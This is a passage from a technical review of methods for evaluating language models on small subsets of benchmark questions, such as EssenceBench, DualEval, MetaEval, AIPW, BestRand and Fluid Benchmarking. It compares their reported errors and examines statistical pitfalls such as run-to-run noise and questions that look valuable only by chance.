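Neither of these methods directly checks the chosen questions for overlap. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, by Wang and colleagues, proposes one that does, called EssenceBench. The paper motivates the method by comparing how redundant various benchmarks are, but it samples only 10 random questions from each. That gives 45 pairs of questions per benchmark, out of about 50 million possible pairs among HellaSwag's 10,000 questions. The comparison illustrates the idea, but the compression experiments provide better evidence.

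EssenceBench begins with the filter on wording and response patterns described earlier. Two GSM8K problems that it matched by wording are about the lockers of Zack, Timothy and Peter. One gives the size of Peter's locker and asks for Timothy's, and the other does the reverse. Two problems that it matched by response pattern have different stories, one about silver and gold pesos and the other about marks on a history test, but both need several steps of arithmetic with proportions or weights.

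The filter goes through the questions in their original order, so which ones it keeps depends partly on how the benchmark's developers arranged them. As written, the published rule can also drop a question for resembling one it has already dropped. Wang and colleagues loosened the thresholds for MMLU because so many of its questions resemble one another that the usual thresholds would have removed too many.

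The next step is a *genetic algorithm*, a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of random subsets, each with the required number of questions, and repeats four operations:

1. It rates each subset by fitting a curve from subset scores to full scores on some models and measuring the prediction error on others.
2. It picks pairs of parents, favouring subsets with low errors, and creates a new subset from each pair. A question in both parents always passes to the child, and a question in only one of them passes with a probability of one half.
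3. It adds or removes a few questions at random, so that the search can reach combinations that neither parent suggests.
4. It randomly adds or drops questions until the child has the right size.

For example, the parents {1, 4, 7} and {1, 5, 9} always pass on question 1, which they share, and might produce the child {1, 4, 9}. The search requires no explanation of why this combination works. It also evaluates the questions as a group, whereas a ranking by Fisher information scores each question separately.

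After each search, a second statistical model estimates how much each question contributed to the best subsets. EssenceBench then searches within three groups of questions: those with high contributions, those with low contributions and a random selection. The next round uses the questions from the most successful group. Including the low group lets the method reconsider questions that the best early subsets happened to leave out.

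The researchers tested the method on five benchmarks with data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They set aside a tenth of the models, spread evenly across the range of scores. The table gives root mean square errors in percentage points, including those from the researchers' own run of metabench's method.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | Random choice | metabench's method | EssenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
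| GSM8K | 50 | 3.69 | 3.53 | 2.77 |
| GSM8K | 100 | 2.85 | 2.43 | 1.67 |
| GSM8K | 500 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| HellaSwag | 50 | 2.57 | 2.43 | 2.26 |
| HellaSwag | 100 | 1.81 | 1.69 | 1.57 |
| HellaSwag | 500 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| MMLU | 50 | 3.50 | 2.43 | 2.41 |
| MMLU | 100 | 2.29 | 2.09 | 1.83 |
| MMLU | 500 | 1.17 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

On GSM8K, 100 questions chosen by EssenceBench predicted scores about as well as 250 random ones. The benefit was much smaller on HellaSwag, where 50 chosen questions did about as well as 65 random ones. Cutting HellaSwag from 10,000 questions to 50 gave an error of 2.3 points with chosen questions and 2.6 with random ones, so most of the reduction is possible without choosing carefully.

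Even that difference is uncertain, because the results vary between runs. The error for 50 ARC questions is 2.05 in an appendix but 2.40 in the main results. This variation is larger than EssenceBench's advantage over choosing at random at 50 HellaSwag questions. The advantage at 100 GSM8K questions is several times larger, so it is much more certain.

Longer searches did not always reduce the error. With 50 GSM8K questions and two rounds of refinement, tripling the number of generations raised the error from 2.77 to 3.01. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive exploration, but the search may instead have overfit to the models it used to rate the subsets. With five rounds, the extra generations lowered the error slightly, from 2.47 to 2.40.

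The experiment most relevant to redundancy compared the full method with a version that skipped the filter. On GSM8K, the filter reduced the error, mainly for small subsets. This makes sense because a repeated question wastes a larger share of a small subset. In a larger subset, the search is likely to find enough useful questions even if some near-copies remain.

The best-known claim about EssenceBench, which Wang and colleagues make in the abstract of the 2026 conference version, is that 50 HellaSwag questions are enough to keep 95% of models within 5% of their true rank. The detailed results in the 2025 version don't support this figure. In those results, 73.8% of models stayed within 5% of their true rank and 94.6% within 10%. On a leaderboard of 1,000 models, a shift of 10% is 100 places. With 400 questions, every model stayed within 5%.

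### DualEval: concentration within one group of models

Li and colleagues report the strongest result for a small group of leading models. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, sets of 400 to 600 questions in coding, mathematics and other specialist knowledge. Half of each set came from static benchmarks with right and wrong answers, such as SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The other half came from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers to open-ended prompts. An AI system trained on human preferences scored the models' responses to these prompts.

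Li and colleagues averaged the usual Fisher information over the 18 models for the static questions and used a related formula for the open-ended prompts. They then kept the questions with the highest values and re-estimated the models' abilities. In all three fields, the top 10% of questions gave a Spearman's rho of at least 0.95 with the full ranking, and the top 30% gave at least 0.99. These figures are for static questions and open-ended prompts combined, and they don't report figures for the static questions alone.

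One coding problem, "Stone XOR", is an example of such a question. Only five of the 18 models solved it, all among the strongest. Its estimated discrimination is 72.7, compared with 2 for the "sharp" question in the first section's example. By the usual formula, its information is about 1,320 for a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty, but less than 4 for a model whose ability differs from it by just 0.1. The question is therefore extremely good at separating models just above that difficulty from those just below it, but almost useless for comparing models elsewhere on the scale.

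Selecting questions by discrimination alone worked nearly as well as selecting by Fisher information. Selecting questions whose difficulty was closest to the models' typical ability was less reliable.

The main limitation is that the study used the same 18 models to choose the subset and to test it. It used their answers to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination, selected the subset using those estimates, and then ranked the same models on the subset with the estimates held fixed. If the stronger models passed a question by luck, it would get a high discrimination estimate and enter the subset, where the same lucky answers would help reproduce the full ranking.

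Selecting questions for their agreement with the total scores can greatly inflate the subset's correlation with those scores. Suppose 18 models answer 600 questions by tossing coins, so that no model is better than another. Scores on a random 60 questions would correlate with the total scores at about 0.32. If an analyst instead keeps the 60 questions that agree best with the totals, a rough calculation puts the correlation at about 0.97. Those questions would reproduce the ranking almost perfectly, but the ranking would be due to chance and would not hold for a new set of answers.

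Real models do not answer at random, and the fitted model reproduced 88% to 92% of the right-or-wrong results, so much of the concentration is probably real. But a correlation of 0.95 under this design doesn't show how much of it is real, or how well the same 10% of questions would rank a nineteenth model.

The full ranking is also uncertain. When Li and colleagues resampled the questions, the three best and three worst models stayed within about one place, but the 95% intervals for models in the middle covered four to six places. With 18 models, a rho of 0.95 between the subset and full rankings means a typical shift of about 1.6 places, which is no larger than the uncertainty in the full ranking.

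### MetaEval: using the wrong answers too

In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues use both whether a model answered correctly and which wrong option it chose if it didn't. In their statistical model, every option has a plausibility score, b, and a language model is in one of two states on each question, "known" or "unknown". In the known state, the right option's score rises by d, which serves as the question's discrimination. The probability of choosing an option is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each option's score.

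If four options are equally plausible, a language model in the unknown state picks the right one 25% of the time. A model in the known state picks it 71% of the time if d is 2, 95% if d is 4, and 11% if d is −1. When d is negative, the models that should do better on a question therefore do worse. The researchers found many questions with negative values of d in MuSR, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Wrong answer keys are one possible cause, as they are for negative question-total correlations.

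MetaEval builds a subset by clustering the questions by their discrimination, the plausibility of their options and the abilities they require, then keeping one question per cluster. tinyBenchmarks takes a similar approach but describes each question differently. MetaEval can also predict the answers to the remaining questions and combine these predictions with the observed score.

The researchers fitted the model to results from 80% of 213 language models and tested it on the rest. They kept 125 questions from each of three smaller benchmarks and 300 from each of two larger ones. Across the five benchmarks, the average error was 2.7 points without the prediction step and 2.3 points with it. The error was lowest on MMLU-Pro, at 1.2 points using 300 of about 12,000 questions (2.5%). A random sample of 300 questions would be off by about 2.3 points on average for a language model that scores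 50%.

The subsets keep a larger percentage of the questions on smaller benchmarks. For GPQA, 125 questions are 23% of the 546 in the version used. Clustering GPQA questions by simple right-or-wrong patterns gave a smaller error than clustering them by discrimination, 2.1 points against 2.7. The paper suggests that random answers to questions with low discrimination may have weakened the discrimination-based method.

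Predictions from the most discriminating questions had average errors 4.8 to 7.9 points lower, depending on the benchmark, than predictions from questions whose discrimination was near zero. Using more than 25 of the most discriminating questions brought little further improvement. The difference in errors is good evidence that some questions are much more useful than others, because the questions were chosen without data from the language models in the test. But 25 questions may not be enough to predict a score precisely, since the errors can level off well above zero.

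### A benchmark that would not shrink

Selection failed on BBQ, a test of social bias. *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a Stanford course project by Ramprasath, selected questions from six benchmarks by Fisher information. On 565 MMLU questions, the top 5% gave a Spearman's rho of 0.96 and the top 20% gave 0.99. On 1,000 BBQ questions, the same shares gave only 0.42 and 0.63. As in DualEval, the project tested the selection on the same models it had used to choose the questions, which makes the low BBQ figures more surprising.

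Ramprasath calls BBQ irreducible and suggests that it measures several separate biases. That could explain why a method that assumes a single ability chose questions poorly, but not why random subsets also did poorly (0.31 with 5% of the questions and 0.58 with 20%). A random 200 questions would normally include every type of bias in about the right proportions.

These random results give an estimate of the full score's reliability, by the same reasoning as the Spearman–Brown formula. Both BBQ figures imply a reliability of about 0.5, while the corresponding MMLU figures imply about 0.96. Two versions of BBQ with 1,000 comparable questions each would therefore rank these 42 models quite differently. On this reading, BBQ is hard to shorten because its full ranking is unstable, not because each question is valuable.

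The evidence is too limited to settle the question. According to the project's text, BBQ correlates below 0.5 with all five other benchmarks, which would be consistent with low reliability. But the project's correlation table lists correlations of 0.85 or more with four of them.

### Reversals that a high correlation hides

A rank correlation can be close to 1 even when the subset gets every close comparison wrong. Spearman's rho depends on the squares of the number of places each model moves, added up and compared with the total for a fully reversed ranking, so small moves in a long list barely lower it.

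If a subset reverses the order of the top ten models on a 100-model leaderboard and leaves the other 90 in place, Spearman's rho is still 0.998. If it instead swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on, every model is in the wrong place and rho is 0.9994. The same swaps on a ten-model leaderboard would give 0.94, so correlations from leaderboards of different lengths are hard to compare.

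For real models on GSM8K, EssenceBench's 50-question subset produced a ranking that correlated with the full benchmark's at a rho of 0.987. The subset put 93.9% of model pairs in the right order, but only 23.7% of models were within 1% of their true rank. About a fifth of the true top 50 were missing from the subset's top 50, if the published figure is simply the share of models that appear in both lists.

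When a benchmark separates its best models poorly, the choice of questions can also change which one ranks first. Wang, Wu and colleagues kept all the questions but gave more weight to those with higher discrimination. The top six models kept their places on MMLU-Pro, but the leading model on MuSR fell to sixth. Selecting only high-discrimination questions is effectively the same kind of reweighting, since all the other questions get a weight of zero.

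The risk that a subset will put two models in the wrong order is easier to judge from its prediction error than from its rank correlation. EssenceBench's prediction error was 1.67 points with 100 GSM8K questions. If the errors for two models are independent and roughly normal, the subset will reverse a true gap of 1 point about one time in three, and a gap of 5 points less than one time in fifty. On a leaderboard whose scores are spread evenly over 60 points, about five pairs in six are more than 5 points apart, so the rank correlation mostly reflects pairs that are easy to order.

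## Tests on random samples and stronger models

Most subset experiments, including those on EssenceBench and DualEval, test a method on the calibration models or on models much like them. Evaluators more often need to test a new model that may be stronger than any earlier one. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks in both situations.

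The benchmarks included MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K, some older language tasks, and ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Each had full results for 83 to 448 models. To test the methods on similar models, the researchers calibrated them on a random three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. For stronger models, they calibrated the methods on the weakest half and tested them on the strongest 30%. Each method estimated a test model's score on the full benchmark from the model's results on only 50 questions.

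### Random questions with a regression

One of the best methods on similar models makes no attempt to choose good questions:

1. Draw 50 questions at random.
2. Look up how each calibration model did on those 50 questions and on the full benchmark.
3. Fit a *ridge regression*, which gives each question a weight so that the weighted results come close to the full scores. It penalises large weights, so the fit depends less on the quirks of a few calibration models.
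4. Give the 50 questions to the new model and apply the weights to its results.

With two questions instead of 50, the fitted formula might start at 40 points, then add 25 for passing question 1 and 5 for passing question 2. A model that passes only question 1 would get an estimate of 65%, while its plain average on the two questions is 50%. Question 1 has the larger weight because models that pass it also tend to pass many other questions.

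The table compares this method with five others. It gives the average error in percentage points across the 19 benchmarks.

| Questions | Estimate | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random | Regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| One per cluster | Average weighted by cluster size | 4.9 | 5.6 |
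| tinyBenchmarks | Weighted average plus item response model | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random | AIPW (explained below) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On similar models, the regression cut the error of a plain average by a mean of 37% across the benchmarks. The tinyBenchmarks method, which chooses its questions carefully, cut it by 30%. Choosing the best of 10,000 random subsets raised the regression's error reduction only to 42%.

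This is good evidence that questions are predictable from one another, because the regression can beat a plain average only if results on the 50 questions are related to results on the rest. It also counts against the idea that a few special questions contain nearly all the information, since a random sample of 50 would usually miss most of them.

The result is weaker evidence that choosing questions carefully is pointless. Suppose one question in a hundred were exceptionally useful. Random sets of 50 would contain an average of half such a question each, and even the set with the most, out of 10,000, would probably contain only about five. A method that deliberately selected these questions could fill all 50 places with them, so a search among random subsets is little evidence of how much such a method could gain.

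Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also write that plain random sampling beats every other method when it uses twice as many questions. Their averages for similar models don't support this. A plain average of 100 random questions had an error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 for 50 questions with the regression.

### Choosing questions that don't repeat one another

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) tested a more deliberate way to choose questions. The method starts with the question whose results are most informative about the total score, then adds questions one at a time. At each step it picks the question with the highest ratio of information about the total score to average information shared with the questions already chosen. A copy of a chosen question therefore gets a low ratio, even if it separates the models well.

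They combined this with a regression that also includes pairs of questions, so that passing both can count for more, or less, than the sum of their separate weights. With 30 calibration models and 5% of the questions, the combination gave smaller errors and better rankings than a regression on random questions, and also did better than the best of 10,000 random subsets. These results are for benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. On tasks with graded scores, such as summarising documents, the chosen subsets were not consistently better than those from the random search.

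Choosing questions only by their relation to the total, without regard to overlap between them, made the results worse, which is direct evidence that avoiding redundant questions helps. But Bowyer and colleagues also greatly improved older methods by keeping the subsets those methods chose and replacing only the last step with the new regression. For models similar to the calibration models, a good regression seems to improve results more than careful choice of questions, which adds a modest further gain.

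### Why the gains disappear on stronger models

When the test models were stronger than the calibration models, a regression on random questions had three times the error of a plain average. Adding questions barely reduced the regression's error, which was still 11.1 points with 200 questions, while the plain average's error had fallen to 2.0 points.

The two-question formula above shows one cause, since it can't give any model more than 70%, even one that would answer every question in the benchmark correctly. A regression on 50 questions has a similar problem, because the penalty on large weights pulls estimates towards the calibration models' average. Questions that nearly all the weak models failed also tend to get small weights, because results on them hardly varied, so a strong model gets little credit for passing them. Bowyer and colleagues found the same distortion in their method,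 which tended to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest. They advise against using it on models much better or worse than the calibration models.

A carefully chosen subset can also saturate, because questions that separated the old models well may be easy for new ones. New models may fail in new ways, too. Suppose the old models passed or failed a group of 300 questions together, depending on whether they could do long division. One question could then represent all 300. A new model that can divide might still fail 60 of them because it misreads tables, but scoring it on the one question would give it credit for either all 300 or none.

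To check whether unfamiliar patterns of failure mattered, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured how much more often two models agree on a question than chance would predict. Two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions, because both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5, because 84% is halfway between 68% and 100%. For nearly all the methods, errors tended to be larger on models less similar to the calibration models. With the regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. The plain average showed no such tendency.

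The regressions added much more error than the choice of questions did. On stronger models, picking one question per cluster and taking a weighted average gave an error of 5.6 points, and tinyBenchmarks' method gave 4.7, both fairly close to the 4.6 of a plain random sample. Subsets chosen with weak models can therefore still give usable scores for stronger ones, but they are no more accurate than a random sample.

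These are also errors in scores rather than rankings. As with subset X in the previous section, an error shared by all the strong models doesn't necessarily change their order.

### Correcting a random sample

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt propose a correction based on *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), a technique for estimating an average when some values are missing. It weights each observed value by the inverse of the chance of observing it. In a random sample every question has the same chance, so the weights are equal and the correction comes from the "augmented" part, which predicts the missing results.

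For each new model, the method fits a regression to the 50 sampled questions, predicting the new model's result on a question from the calibration models' results on it. It then predicts the new model's results on all the other questions. With N questions in the benchmark and n in the sample, the estimate is:

sample score + (N − n)/N × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sample)

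Suppose a model passes 60% of 50 questions sampled from a benchmark of 1,000. If the predictions average 60% for the sample and 52% for the other 950 questions, the sample was probably easier than the rest. The corrected estimate for the whole benchmark is 60 − 0.95 × 8, or 52.4%.

If the calibration models' results don't help predict the new model's results, the two average predictions should be about equal, so the correction is small and the estimate stays close to the plain sample score. This makes AIPW much safer than a regression that estimates the full score directly.

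AIPW reduced the error of a plain average by 30% on similar models and by 12.6% on stronger models, where it improved on the average in 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The reduction on stronger models fell to 2.3% with 200 questions instead of 50. Bowyer and colleagues also found AIPW the best method in a similar test on stronger models.

A gain of 12.6% is useful but small. The square-root rule for random samples implies that adding about 15 questions to a sample of 50 would have the same effect as AIPW. If calibration models have already answered the full benchmark, AIPW takes almost no extra work. Otherwise, asking the extra questions is much simpler.

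A later method, BestRand, improves the random sample itself. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Is Almost Enough* that a sample that is too easy for one model is usually too easy for the others, so testing more models doesn't average out the error. In the earlier example, 100 random questions at 80% accuracy gave a standard error of 4 points. If two models' results typically correlate at 0.25 across questions, the paper's formula implies that the models share an error with a standard deviation of about 2 points, however many models the evaluator tests.

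BestRand is designed to find a sample without this shared error. It draws a random pool four times the size of the final subset and tests five "probe" models on it. It then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the probe models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. This selects for a representative combination of questions rather than for individually informative ones.

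Ling and colleagues tested the method on 70 benchmarks, including tests of agents and of models that take images. When the calibration models had low scores and the test models had high ones, the average error was 1.7 points for BestRand's samples, 2.0 for random samples, 2.5 for tinyBenchmarks' method, and 5.6 for choosing one question per cluster. The order was the same when the calibration models were old and the test models were new. However, every method had only five calibration models in the main comparison, which is too few for methods that learn from past results. With hundreds or thousands of calibration models, the best of those methods did about as well as BestRand.

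BestRand is a cheap improvement that works on stronger models, but since it targets a shared error, it should help scores more than rankings.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Another reply to the problem of stronger models is to stop giving every model the same questions. Hofmann and colleagues call their version of this Fluid Benchmarking. It borrows from computerised school tests that become harder or easier as the pupil answers, and repeats a simple loop:

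1. Start with an estimate of the model's ability.
2. Pick the unused question with the highest Fisher information at that ability.
3. Ask the question, then re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.
4. Go back to step 2 until the evaluator's limit on questions is reached.

Suppose every question has a discrimination of 2, and the prior for ability is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loop starts with a question of difficulty 0. If the model passes, its estimated ability rises to about 0.5, and the next question has a difficulty of 0.5. A second pass raises the estimate to 0.9. If the model then fails a question of difficulty 0.9, the estimate drops to about 0.6. The model's final score is its ability estimate, because the share of right answers would mean little when each model gets different questions.

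Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks with six models, using 61 to 94 versions of each model saved during training. They also scored random questions with the same item response model, to separate the effect of choosing questions from the effect of the ability scale. The table gives results with 100 questions.

| Measure | Random, share correct | Random, ability estimate | Fluid Benchmarking |
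|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark, in places | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Movement of the training curve relative to its net change | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Correlation between score and training progress | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The ability scale accounts for most of the improvement in predicting ranks. When both used that scale with 500 questions, random and adaptive choice predicted ranks almost equally well, with errors of 8.4 and 8.3 places. This fits Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's results for similar models, where how answers were turned into a score mattered more than how questions were chosen.

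Adaptive choice made a much greater difference to noise during training. The second row gives the sum of all rises and falls between consecutive saved versions, divided by the overall change, so a steadily rising curve would have a value of about 1. The value was 18 to 20 with random questions and about 6 with Fluid Benchmarking. A developer could therefore tell much sooner whether a training run was still improving.

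The third row is Hofmann and colleagues' measure of saturation. If more training keeps raising the score, the benchmark still has room to measure progress. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions went up and down without a clear trend, while its ability as estimated by Fluid Benchmarking kept rising. Over the whole run, estimated ability had a correlation of 0.99 with training progress, compared with 0.91 for accuracy on random questions.

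Fluid Benchmarking also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a set of 100 MMLU questions, compared with 0.75 in a set chosen at random. Mislabelled questions often have low discrimination, so the method rarely selects them.

These results partly answer the objection about stronger models, because the method chooses harder questions as the model improves. But the experiment followed models through training, and most of the saved versions were probably within the ability range of the 102 calibration models. Above that range, the method runs out of questions that it can rank by difficulty. Even within the range, adaptively chosen questions don't always work better than random ones, and on SafetyBench they did worse.

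### TailoredBench and other ways to choose

TailoredBench builds a separate subset for each model but adapts only once. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first give each new model the same ten questions and find the calibration models with the most similar results. They then group the benchmark's questions by how these similar models performed and add one question from each new group. They estimate the new model's results on the remaining questions, adjusting for how difficult those questions were for the similar models.

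Across five benchmarks, with 20 to 40 questions per model, TailoredBench reduced the error by an average of 31% compared with the best of three other methods. With 30 HellaSwag questions, the error was 1.8 points instead of 4.3. With 150, TailoredBench and tinyBenchmarks' method both had an error of 1.2 points. The comparison didn't include random sampling with a regression, so the results don't show whether TailoredBench would beat that simpler method.

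Matching each model with similar ones addresses new patterns of failure, as long as similar models exist. Yuan and colleagues found that new models tended to match older ones from their own family. In their main tests, they split the models at random, so most new models probably had close relatives among the calibration models. The first model of a new kind, or one stronger than all the rest, might have none.

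The method's accuracy also seems to depend on the test setup. On GSM8K, Yuan and colleagues report errors of 2.9 to 3.5 points, but *Learning More from Less* (2026) retested the method and found errors of 6.4 to 7.9 points. Differences in the models or the number of questions could explain the gap.

*Scales++* (2025) chooses questions by the mental demands they make, rather than by old models' failures. Using 0.25% of the data, it predicted scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard with an average error of 3.2%. This approach removes the risk of tuning the subset to old models, but the chosen questions can still become too easy.

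### Predicting from patchy records

Methods that learn from past results usually need calibration models that have all answered the same questions, but real records are less complete. Every Eval Ever, a public collection of results on individual questions, covers only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and 59% of its model pairs have no benchmark in common.

In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare models that have answered different questions. They convert the text of every question and answer into an embedding, and treat two models as similar if they give similar answers to similar questions. To predict a model's score on a task, they average the scores of the five most similar models with results for that task.

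They tested this on 93 models and 18 tasks from the HELM leaderboard, giving each model its own random questions. With one question per task, the estimates were off by an average of 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 for the model's score on that single question. With eight questions per task, the model's score on those questions was more accurate, with an average error of 9.2 points compared with 10.9 for the estimates. A weighted mix of the two reduced the error to 7.3 points. An item response model had an error of about 34 points in both cases, because it couldn't place the models on a common scale without shared questions.

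When predicting a new model's score, Helm and colleagues excluded every other model from the same developer. This is stricter than a random split, but it doesn't test the method on stronger models. The method averages five known scores, so it can't predict a score above the best so far unless it also uses the new model's own results on the task. The researchers also deleted results at random to imitate missing data, while real gaps depend on factors such as a model's developer and release date. An error of 7 points may be good enough for deciding which benchmarks to run, but not for ranking leading models.

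*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing benchmark totals in a table of scores, instead of single answers. It also estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different prediction methods disagree. A warning that a prediction is unreliable would be especially useful for a model unlike any in the records.

### What adaptive choice costs

Fluid Benchmarking needs only a few dozen answers from each new model, but calibrating it required full results from 102 others. Public leaderboards already have such results, but for a new or private benchmark, someone has to produce them. Hofmann and colleagues also recommend updating the calibration regularly as models improve. *BayesAME* (2026), a newer method that can set the number of questions automatically, also relies on full results from earlier models.

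Giving models different questions also makes their scores harder to compare. A mistaken difficulty estimate largely cancels out when both models answer the question, but it can change which model comes out ahead when only one does. Readers also can't check the result by counting right answers. Fluid Benchmarking uses each answer to choose the next question, so an evaluator can't run all the questions at once, as they could with a fixed list.

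These drawbacks are easiest to justify when a developer tests hundreds of versions of one model during training, because the developer can reuse the calibration and greatly reduce noise. A shared random sample, with AIPW where past results exist, is safer for comparing a few new models that may be stronger than all earlier ones.

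## Audits and simulations: when an unusual question reflects noise

Every method for choosing questions relies on estimates from a limited number of answers, and noise in those answers can make a useless question look valuable. The question may be faulty, for example because its answer key is wrong. Models may answer it differently from one run to the next, or an evaluator may search through so many questions that some stand out by luck. Any of these could explain why the weakest model passed question 5 in the toy matrix and the strongest failed it.

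### Answers that change from run to run

Most response records hold one answer per model and question. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, the record contains a 1 or a 0 depending on luck, and that luck is unrelated to the model's luck on other questions. It therefore weakens the correlations between questions, an effect called *attenuation*. Charles Spearman's formula from 1904 gives its size:

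observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

Here, reliability is the correlation between two runs of the same models on one question. Suppose half the models have an 85% chance of passing and the other half have a 15% chance. Two runs would correlate at 0.49, so the reliability is about 0.5. If two questions with a reliability of 0.5 have a true correlation of 0.8, the correlation measured from one answer per model will be 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.4.

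The variance the two questions appear to share, which is the squared correlation, falls from 64% to 16%. An evaluator looking for distinct questions would see two fairly independent ones instead of two similar ones. Effective dimensionality also depends on squared correlations, so random answers raise it.

Averaging several runs restores most of the correlation. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

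| Runs per model | Reliability of each question | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

An analyst can also correct the observed correlation with Spearman's formula, which divides it by the square root of the product of the two questions' reliabilities. This takes less work but is riskier, because a small error in the reliabilities can change the result a lot. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.4 and both reliabilities are truly 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.8, but estimating both reliabilities as 0.4 would raise it to 1 and make the questions look identical.

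In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked one model, Qwen3-8B, every question in six benchmarks 50 times and compared separate blocks of its answers. The model's success rates on the questions had a Spearman's rho of at least 0.84 between blocks, which is some evidence that the questions a model usually passes are quite repeatable. But this correlation is across questions for one model, whereas the reliability in Spearman's formula is across models for one question. That reliability could be much lower if the models have similar chances of passing.

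### Lucky questions

The earlier example had 18 models, as in DualEval, and 600 questions on which success is unrelated to ability. Even if the models' answers were perfectly stable, the observed correlations between each question and ability would vary by chance around the true value of zero.

A standard approximation by the statistician Ronald Fisher gives the size of this variation. The inverse hyperbolic tangent of a correlation has a roughly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For 18 models, this is 0.26. The top tenth of a normal distribution begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 600 values is typically about 3 standard deviations above it. These points correspond to correlations of 0.32 and 0.65.

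| Models | Correlation at which the top tenth begins | Largest correlation among 600 useless questions |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Chance can also make ordinary questions look unusual. If 600 questions all have a true correlation of 0.3 with ability, about 70 will show a negative correlation when 18 models are tested. With 100 models, probably one or none will. An evaluator who finds questions that strong models fail and weak models pass should first check how many models were tested. Shuffling the results, as Sha and Zhao did for BigCodeBench, shows how strong chance patterns are in a particular results matrix.

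In educational and psychological testing, this problem is called *capitalization on chance*. Veldkamp, Matteucci and de Jong (2012) explain that selecting questions by maximum information favours those with overestimated discrimination. The error is magnified because maximum information depends on the square of discrimination. If a question's true discrimination is 1 and its estimate is 1.5, its maximum information appears to be 0.56 instead of 0.25.

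The danger grows as a smaller share of the questions is selected, according to *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)*, a study of a health questionnaire. The highest discrimination estimates also tend to be the least certain. In that study, the estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with their standard errors. However, penalising the highest estimates for their uncertainty would hardly have changed the ranking of the questions, so the problem isn't always serious in practice.

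The problem is likely to be more serious for language models, because there are fewer models to test than people. *Computerized adaptive testing* (2012) simulated it with 500 to 2,000 test-takers and, in the most selective case, a test of 20 questions from a bank of 788, or 2.5%. Many benchmark studies have only a few dozen models, and a 100-question version of MMLU keeps about 0.7% of the questions.

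When noise affects which questions are selected, the final scores also look more precise than they are. Adaptive tests usually treat the estimated properties of questions as exact, which makes their standard errors too small. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* warns that a test that stops once it reaches a target precision may therefore stop too early.

Testing more models would not solve every problem with highly discriminating questions. *Item discrimination: When more is worse* describes questions that also depend on a second, unwanted trait correlated with ability, which gives able people an additional advantage. For language models, that trait could be practice with a particular answer format. Such a question would separate strong models from weak ones very sharply, and would do so again with new models, but part of the separation would come from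 practice with the format.

### Can software identify useless questions?

In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) tested whether item response software can find questions with no discrimination. They simulated 1,000 models answering 1,000 questions. Depending on the version, between 5% and 50% of the questions had a discrimination of exactly zero, and the rest had values between 0.5 and 1. They fitted the two-parameter model with five methods, including their own, and treated every question with a non-zero discrimination estimate as useful.

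All the methods kept every useful question, but they also kept too many useless ones. The Python package py-irt performed worst, giving no meaningful indication of which questions were useless. The R package mirt returned no result when 40% or 50% of the questions had zero discrimination, though this failure is easier to notice than a wrong result.

The errors come partly from keeping every question with a non-zero estimate. If the estimates for useless questions vary evenly around zero, about half of them will be positive by luck. A higher cut-off would help a great deal. With 1,000 models and a question of average difficulty, a useless question's estimated discrimination varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The weakest useful questions in the simulation have a discrimination of 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.25 would separate the two groups almost perfectly, provided the software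 estimates discrimination accurately.

With 18 models, the same standard deviation would be about 0.47. Useless questions would often get estimates above 0.5, and no cut-off could separate them from the weaker useful ones. Most real benchmarks would therefore be harder than the simulation.

### Low correlations as a warning

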